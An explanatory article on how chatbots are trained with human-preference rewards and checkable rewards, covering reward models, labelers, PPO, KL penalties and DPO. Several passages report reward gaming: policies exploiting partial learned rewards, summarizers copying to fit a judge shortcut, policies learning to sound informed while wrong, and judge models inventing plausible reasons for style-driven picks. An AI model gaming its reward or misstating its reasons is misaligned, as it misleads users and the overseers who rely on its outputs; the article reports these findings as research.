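# Training chatbots on human preferences: helpfulness, toxicity, and why checkable rewards work differently

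## Rewards, language models and two sources of feedback

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, which its developers have trained further to answer people usefully and without abuse. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For open-ended conversation, the reward has to reflect what people like, so developers get it from a second network trained on people's judgments. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a math problem or a piece of code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward, which is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Leading chatbots go through both, after two earlier stages of training that use no rewards.

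### Predicting text and imitating answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. To generate text, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

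A pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world but is still an odd conversation partner. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, continued "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then drifted through executive orders, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. The model was working correctly, since text like this does follow such words on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, responded to the same words with two sentences saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms.

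Pretrained models make up facts, produce toxic text and ignore instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute these failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, an insult may well be the most likely continuation of an angry forum thread, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting it whether or not anyone would want to read it.

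Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, with demonstrations from a team of contractors. According to Lambert, around a million prompts now provide a good basis for the later stages, and most of the example replies come from other models. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" instead of more questions about other capitals.

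*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three limits of imitation. Training penalizes an invented fact about as much as an unexpected synonym, because both depart from the example. The model also has to give probability to every example in the collection, including the careless ones. And in training it always continues a person's text, whereas in use it continues its own, so an early slip can lead to situations the examples never covered. More examples help with some of these problems, but imitation cannot teach the model which of two fluent replies is better.

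### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning the thing that acts is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model itself, and the action is a whole reply. Training goes round a loop:

1. Take a prompt from a prepared collection.
2. Let the policy write one or more replies, drawing tokens at random according to its probabilities, so that the replies differ.
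3. Give each reply a reward.
4. Change the parameters slightly, so that the better replies become more probable and the worse ones less so.
5. Repeat with other prompts and the changed policy.

This is a simpler setting than the games and robots for which researchers developed the method. In the standard setup for text, one prompt and one reply make a complete episode, whereas a move in a game changes the board and so affects what the player faces next. The reward is a single number for the whole reply, so a reply of three hundred tokens gets no indication of which sentence earned it. Training can estimate that only statistically, over many replies.

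Step 4 is a policy-gradient update. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, one line covers its essentials:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(*y* | *x*)

Here θ are the policy's parameters, and πθ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives reply *y* to prompt *x*. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ, is the direction of parameter change that makes this reply more likely. A measures how good the reply was compared with what the policy usually writes. The update moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

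Suppose the policy writes four answers to an arithmetic problem, and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the right answer an A of 0.75 and each wrong answer an A of −0.25, so the update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate A and how they limit the size of each update.

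All of this only required a person or program to score the policy's answers; nobody had to write example answers. Bad answers were useful too. But the policy must already produce a good reply occasionally, or there is nothing to strengthen. This is one reason reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and, usually, supervised fine-tuning.

Many small updates can carry a policy a long way from where it began, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the policy's own replies:

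KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over replies *y* from π of [log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*)]

The result is zero when the two models behave identically. Imagine a prompt with only two possible replies, to each of which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5. A policy that has moved to 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.37. If the reference model had given the now-favored reply a probability of only 0.01, the same policy would have a divergence of about 3.8. The measure thus grows fastest when a policy takes up replies that the original model would almost never have written. (People in the field call it a distance, which is loose, because swapping the two models changes the answer.)

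In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward. This deduction, known as the KL penalty, kept the policy's text varied, coherent and close to the kind of text on which their learned reward was still reliable. In a test with an artificial reward for cheerful text, letting the policy move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the writing less natural.

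### A difficult letter and a sum

So far we have treated the reward as just a number, but two requests show why its source matters a great deal. One person asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a brother after two years of silence over an inheritance, and another asks it to multiply 17 by 24.

One sensible reader of the letter might want the apology in the first line, while another might think this concedes too much and prefer to begin with a shared memory. Neither is mistaken, and there is no answer key to settle the disagreement. The correct answer to the sum is 408 rather than 398, whoever reads it.

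A reward for the letter is a subjective reward. It represents people's judgment of quality, and competent judges can disagree without either being wrong. A reward for the sum can be a verifiable reward, which a program called the checker computes from the reply by a fixed rule.

People disagree about which text is best even when they have defined the task themselves. When members of Ziegler and colleagues' own team picked the best of four short texts, they agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. In later work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers comparing two summaries agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from haste or misreading, and neither figure separates these errors from differences in taste.

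A reward can be verifiable even when a task has many right answers. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the team first planned to call these rewards "ground truth". That name fitted arithmetic but not programming, where many different programs can be correct and a set of tests can recognize any of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines a verifiable reward as a deterministic signal that a program can check. Its examples include unit tests and the overlap between a predicted and a true outline in an image. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, wins and losses in games, and factual questions with answers in a database. It also points out that a reply can pass the check without being correct, for instance when a program's tests cover too few cases. The term "verifiable" therefore describes the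 checking procedure, which may not capture what the user needed.

Many requests have both a checkable part and a subjective part. If the estranged writer wants the letter under 200 words and without any mention of the house, a simple program can test the length and search for the word "house", but it can't tell whether the brother will read to the end. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented chat model, describes 29,946 checkable training prompts, exactly half of which combined an ordinary instruction with a constraint that a small function could test. The function rewarded a reply for meeting the constraint, so a dull reply that met it received as much reward as a good one. If a child asks for the sum in order to understand the method, the quality of the explanation matters too, but a program that checks only the final number gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same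 reward.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from human judgment began outside chat. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues were motivated by tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. One network learned to predict the choices, and a policy trained on those predictions while people continued to compare clips. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and a typical comparison took them only three to five seconds.

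The method's main attraction was that people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the policy did. With 700 comparisons, training came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although the policy never had access to the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven, and in Qbert the policy trained with human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task for which no reward function existed.

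"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a failure that matters for later work. When the researchers collected all the comparisons before training and none during it, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the policy was trained to maximize that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

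Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Training it to write in a particular style took few comparisons. After 5,000, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for vivid description. Summarization was harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping the irrelevant opening. Human judges preferred the results to summaries that people had written. The judges' instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some judges apparently treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the models learned to fit that shortcut.

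Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries, this time of Reddit posts, and took much more care over the judging. They trained their judges, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this feedback wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated the human summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries, but people still preferred the summaries from the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length. This was good evidence that, for a task without a right answer, a learned reward could add something that imitation and size had not.

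In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the same method from summarization to the wide range of requests customers sent through OpenAI's programming interface. By their count, nearly 46 percent of those requests asked the model to generate text and another 11 percent asked for ideas, so most of the work was harder to check than arithmetic. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and said in its announcement that it had used the same methods.

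Checkable rewards reached the same scale later, although the idea is older and simpler. Rewarding a correct answer is, in Lambert's phrase, "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and several groups tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023 but didn't get far beyond small experiments. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way on a large scale. *Tulu 3* gave the method its name that November, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, with a description that other developers could follow. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. By 2026, single trial runs in studies of how this training scales could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

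## How human comparisons become a reward score

Suppose a chatbot has written two drafts of the letter to the estranged brother, one opening with the apology and the other with a shared memory. A person hired to judge replies reads both and chooses the second. That choice doesn't give either draft a score, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every reply, including those no person will read. Developers therefore collect many thousands of such choices and use them to train the network that supplies the reward, called the reward model, so that the replies people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

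### Comparing instead of grading

People find it easier to compare replies consistently than to grade each one from 1 to 5, as Christiano and colleagues saw with video clips. A strict grader's 3 may mean the same as a generous grader's 4, whereas in a comparison one person sees both replies at once. People also find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that politeness, tone and creativity are difficult to pin down in a single correct example for a model to imitate.

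As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, developers commonly train on relative judgments but still often keep ratings as extra information. Some interfaces let people show how much better one reply is, for instance on an eight-point scale with no middle option, but the reward model may still learn only which reply won. A comparison also shows only that the winner is better than the alternative on the screen, so one draft of the letter wins even if both would offend the brother.

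### Two ways to collect comparisons

For InstructGPT, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting potentially harmful text. The contractors worked through about 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and ranked between four and nine replies to each. Ranking saves time because ordering *K* replies gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four replies and 36 for nine. The contractors had detailed instructions, but they had only the prompt from which to infer what a customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

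At the AI company Anthropic, the person who asked the question also judged the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had workers chat live with a model about any task that text could handle. At each turn a worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, and the helpfulness collection eventually held about 118,000. (In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke harmful replies.)

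The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied collection would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one, and they selected workers by spot-checking their writing, without testing their judgments. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. Workers had been told that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often chose replies containing broken web links. Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

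Someone who writes the prompt knows what they wanted, which is a clear advantage over OpenAI's contractors. But they may also favor a reply that agrees with them, and Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the replies.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The network converts the prompt and reply into a list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), and the new layer computes the score *r* as a weighted sum of that list. Training then adjusts the whole network.

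To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 point corresponds to 73 percent and a lead of 3 points to 95 percent. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

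loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the shared-memory draft 1.2 and the apology draft 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, it predicts that a labeler will choose the shared-memory draft 69 percent of the time. If the labeler does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler chooses the apology, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the scores toward each other a little more than twice as hard, because the model had given that choice a lower probability.

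If 69 of every 100 labelers prefer the shared memory, the many small pushes in its favor cancel the fewer but larger pushes against it only when its score is 0.8 higher. The reward model thus represents disagreement among labelers as a small gap in score, and the gap is the same whether the other 31 had different taste or were not reading carefully.

Each reply in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same replies so often that it overfitted, learning the particular examples at the expense of anything general. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the network had to process each reply only once.

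Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 10 to both drafts' scores gives 11.2 and 10.4 but leaves the prediction at 69 percent, so comparison data can't show which pair of numbers is right. Labelers also compare only replies to the same prompt, so if the letter scores 1.2 and a recipe written for someone else scores 0.9, we can't conclude that the letter is better. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstration replies averaged zero. This shift cancels out when training measures each reply against the policy's usual replies. The scale of the scores is not arbitrary, however, because doubling the original scores would raise the difference to 1.6 and the prediction to 83 percent.

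The formula also assumes that one scale can describe everyone's choices. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A must beat C 83 percent of the time. Real readers' choices may not follow this pattern. If most readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their preferences.

### How well the scores predict people

Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models on new people by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices for labelers who had contributed training data and 69.6 percent for those who had not. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a score near 100 was not possible because two labelers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals.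 But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of readers in general.

A reward model can often pick the reply people prefer and still give very inaccurate probabilities. Bai and colleagues therefore checked its calibration, or how well the predicted percentages match people's choices. They grouped pairs by the difference in score and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For a difference of 0.8, people should choose it 69 percent of the time. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons came very close to the predicted percentages. Models also trained on the harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than predicted. Within the range of these tests, then, score differences can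 be used to forecast preferences. If a policy's replies gain one point, people like these workers should prefer them to the old ones about 73 percent of the time.

The forecast became less accurate as the replies improved. Bai and colleagues had comparisons from three sources, and they measured one reward model, trained on all three, on unseen examples from each:

- When the replies came from the initial model, accuracy was 74 percent.
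- When an earlier reward model had picked the best of several replies, most often 16, accuracy was 70 percent.
- When the replies came from models already trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy was 67 percent.

Part of this fall is unavoidable, because two good replies tend to be close in quality, and even a perfect forecaster is wrong 40% of the time when the true odds are 60 to 40. The researchers also suggested that telling sophisticated replies apart takes more ability, and that very good replies were rare in the training data.

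The fall matters because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward replies with high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. Early in training, some replies to a prompt are much better than others, and even a rough reward model can usually identify the better ones. Later, most replies are decent and differ little in quality, so the reward model's mistakes account for more of the difference in reward. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of reply, training makes that kind more common.

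One of Bai and colleagues' test examples shows such a mistake. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is confident and well organized but says the Electoral College has 270 electors. (It has 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) The reward models strongly favored the second reply. They may have failed so badly because people wrote both replies, while the models had learned only from text written by language models. Still, a policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound informed even when it was wrong.

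Bai and colleagues addressed this problem by continuing to collect comparisons. Roughly every week, they had workers compare the better replies from their newest policies, then used the results to train new reward models and policies. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the initial model, and the other came in equal parts from all three sources. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set.

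New comparisons are expensive. Lambert says a small contract with a data company lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000, and warns that developers may have to throw out much of the early data.

### AI models as labelers

The cost of human labels is one reason developers began asking language models to choose between replies. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the idea to 2022 work at Anthropic in which an AI model labeled replies for harmlessness and people labeled them for helpfulness. Other groups have since had AI models label entire datasets, or used a language model's judgment directly as the reward. According to Lambert, the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest chatbots is not public.

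In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small amount of human work to curate a large set of comparisons. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from existing public datasets. People checked a small set, using search engines to verify facts and running code where necessary. AI judges then labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Over eight rounds, the team tested its reward model against the human-checked set and looked for new pairs resembling the ones it got wrong. This produced about a million comparisons. AI judges and the existing reward models then filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human help. The team trained its reward models on the final 26 million comparisons, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

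AI judges cost less than human ones but don't always make the same choices. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to judge pairs from 17 public datasets, whose labels came from people, other AI models or benchmark criteria. On average, the judges agreed with the labels 66.5 percent of the time. The researchers also asked the judges about 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86 percent of these narrower questions. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better because they gave different weight to each quality, although all of them found the second plan more specific and nearly all found it more insightful.

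Developers who pick an AI judge therefore also pick its priorities, though they can adjust them. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers about the separate qualities but learned new weights for those qualities from the labels, average agreement rose to 72.0 percent. Different weights do not fully explain why judges disagree, however. Judges that chose different winners agreed only 64 percent of the time about which reply was more factually accurate, and at least some of those disagreements must be mistakes.

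The most recent comparison with real users comes from *DSArena* (2026), a website where people submit a data-analysis task and vote between two reports by AI agents. Three current language models, acting as judges, agreed with the human vote on 66 to 67 percent of 500 pairs. Users gave more weight to figures than the judges did. In the 37 pairs where the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, they chose the more correct report 68 to 78 percent of the time, while users chose it only 41 percent of the time. This sample is small, and the comparison favors the judges because they decided which report was more correct. But if they were mostly right, a reward built from these users' votes would have encouraged better figures at the expense of correctness.

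### Reward models that reason first

The reward models described so far produce a number immediately. Since 2024, many researchers have instead trained models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the model reads a prompt and two replies, reasons at length and names a winner. Reinforcement learning trains it with a reward of +1 for choosing the labeled winner and −1 otherwise. A program can check whether the choice matches the label, but some of the labels were only the opinions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. To turn verdicts into scores, the researchers had the model compare each reply to a prompt with the others and computed ratings like those of chess players, which can serve as rewards.

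To find out what the reasoning contributed, they trained a second judge on the same data to answer without it. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 98.3 percent on the reasoning questions, compared with 90.9 percent for the one that did not. The reasoning judge did worse on difficult chat questions, 81.1 percent to 85.1, and overall the two were less than a point apart. Working through a solution clearly helps a judge find errors in it, but it is much less clear that reasoning helps with questions of taste.

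A judge model's written reasoning can also hide the real basis for its choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RightDiff* that a judge rewarded only for matching labels may learn to pick longer or more heavily formatted replies, because these often win, and then invent better-sounding reasons for picking them. Their model first lists the differences between two replies and marks which ones matter. During training, it earns a reward only if it picks the right winner and its list matches evidence from verified examples. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 76.1 percent on RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a judge. A Skywork model that started from the same language model but outputs only a number scored 82.6 percent. The Skywork model had learned from far more comparisons, so this is not a fair test of the two designs, but it does show that good data can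 matter more than written reasoning.

Showing the judge a reference answer helps even more. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter judge that scored 59.8 percent on a test of recognizing correct replies. Voting among 32 of its judgments raised the score to only 60.4 percent, while giving it a reference answer raised the score to 91.6 percent.

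### What current benchmarks measure

Scores for reward models vary widely with the kind of label they have to predict. The original RewardBench asks for the better of two replies, and the best models now exceed 90 percent. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by placing one good reply among three bad ones, with most of the prompts taken from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. The best model at its release scored 77.2 percent. Liu and colleagues tested many models on both benchmarks and on a third set, in which the labels are real people's preferences:

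| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 |

INF-ORM has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the last. The first two benchmarks mostly contain replies that are wrong, unsafe or off topic, and a model can learn to recognize these without learning much about what people like. Predicting ordinary preferences is still about as hard as it was for the InstructGPT reward models, although the people and prompts differ too much for an exact comparison.

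Reward models also struggle when the prompt makes the preference plain. Zhou and Li (*RMGAP*, 2026) wrote four replies to the same request in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suited one of them. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two replies 70 percent of the time and among four replies 49 percent of the time.

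One part of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. If a chatbot is asked to name a color of the rainbow, for example, red and green are both correct, so a good reward model should score them close to each other and well above a wrong answer. If it arbitrarily favored one, a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to repeat that answer.

A high score on such a benchmark is not enough to choose a reward model. Malik and colleagues trained policies with different reward models and found that the results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The best reward model for one chatbot may therefore be a poor choice for another.

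## Training a chatbot to be helpful with that score

A reward model lets developers train on far more replies than people could read. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy generated roughly 256,000 replies, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each one.

### The training loop

InstructGPT's training repeated the usual loop of writing, scoring and updating about 500 times, with 512 prompts in each batch. Before each update, the software subtracted a KL penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty increased with how likely the policy was to produce the reply, relative to the reference model. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusted the policy's parameters.

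The penalty for a single reply is β times the difference between two log-probabilities, log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*). Suppose a reply has 300 tokens and the policy gives each of them 10 percent more probability than the reference model does. The difference is then about 29. InstructGPT's β was 0.02, so the reply loses 0.57 points, and favoring it raises the total reward only if the reward model scores it more than 0.57 points above the alternatives. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. Their KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the average penalty was usually less than 0.1, and they thought it might have been unnecessary.

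PPO has to decide how far to move the parameters after each batch. Writing replies takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to make several updates from the same batch. But the replies came from the policy as it was before the first update, and they become a worse guide with each change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that repeated updates on the same data often changed a policy so much that they ruined it. Their remedy was to remove the incentive for large changes. For each token, PPO maximizes

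min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. A again measures how much better the result was than expected. PPO gets the expectation from another network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it and the reply did better than expected, raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. If the reply did worse than expected, lowering the probability below 0.08 gains nothing. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way, for example by making part of a bad reply more likely. The objective then counts the full loss, so later updates can correct the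 error.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping is a soft limit because it removes the incentive for a large step but doesn't prevent one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a strict constraint that would take more computation.

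Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its recent version at each step, but five hundred small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits that total change by comparing the policy with the reference model.

### The policy that training aims for

Written as one objective, the training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term favors replies that the reward model predicts people will like. The second, the KL penalty, keeps the policy's text varied and close to what the reward model can score reliably. According to Lambert, the choice of β sets how freely the optimizer can increase reward.

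This objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what β does without training anything. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes

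β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

If a prompt has only three possible replies, the reference model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the reward model ranks them in the opposite order, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, we multiply the starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 to get 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, then divide each result by their total, 2.79. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981.

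| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Reply B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| Reply C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

The policy still writes all three replies with the stronger penalty, but writes Reply C almost every time with the weaker one. Gaining the first 0.65 points of average reward increases KL divergence by 0.32, and gaining the next 0.62 points increases it by more than three times as much.

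In the letter to the estranged brother, the reward model scored the shared-memory opening 0.8 higher than the apology because 69 percent of labelers would choose it. If the reference model wrote both openings equally often, the optimal policy with β = 1 would use the shared memory 69 percent of the time, matching the labelers' split. With β = 0.25 it would do so 96 percent of the time, and with InstructGPT's 0.02 it would practically never open with the apology. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always choose the opening that most labelers prefer, even if the reward model has measured people's preferences perfectly.

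Real training usually ends well short of this optimum. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of their training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which is mathematically expected when a policy has moved only a little from its starting point.

### Direct preference optimization

The equation for the best policy also works in reverse. Given a policy and its reference model, we can calculate the reward for which that policy would be optimal:

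*r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β log Z

In the β = 1 column of the table, the first part of this formula gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for the three replies. These are one point apart, like the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but each is lower by 1.03, which is log Z. For real text nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every reply the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels.

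Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues built a training method on this cancellation, as they explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They put the formula straight into the loss for training a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Lowering this loss trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both terms are zero and the predicted chance of either reply winning is 50 percent. Each comparison then makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. This adjustment is weighted to be largest when the policy's implied scores rank the two replies in the wrong order. When the researchers left out the weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

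Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much simpler to run because it needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of comparisons. InstructGPT's training also needed a reward model, a value function and software to generate replies throughout. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as more stable.

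The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different replies. PPO learns from scores on the policy's current replies, including new kinds of mistakes. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, many of which the policy may no longer write. Rafailov and colleagues used the model that wrote those replies as the reference model when it was available. When it wasn't, they trained a reference model to imitate the preferred replies, which reduced the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the replies.

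According to Lambert, no clearly influential model used DPO in the first months after its paper appeared in May 2023. That changed when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller parameter changes at each step). Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it the usual choice for openly documented models, and variants multiplied through 2024. Lambert still thinks reinforcement learning has continued to win out over simpler methods. He gives informal reasons, writing that reinforcement learning updates "generally help the model a lot" but conceding that this is hard to quantify.

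### How much more people liked the results

Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, the labelers preferred its replies 85 percent of the time.

GPT-3 was a fairly weak opponent because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a request to make GPT-3 behave more like an assistant. With the winning text added, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85 percent to 71 percent. InstructGPT also won about 73 percent of the time against a model of the same size that had only imitated the labelers' demonstrations. The 73 percent figure is the best guide to what preference training itself added, since the 85 percent also includes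 the effect of the demonstrations.

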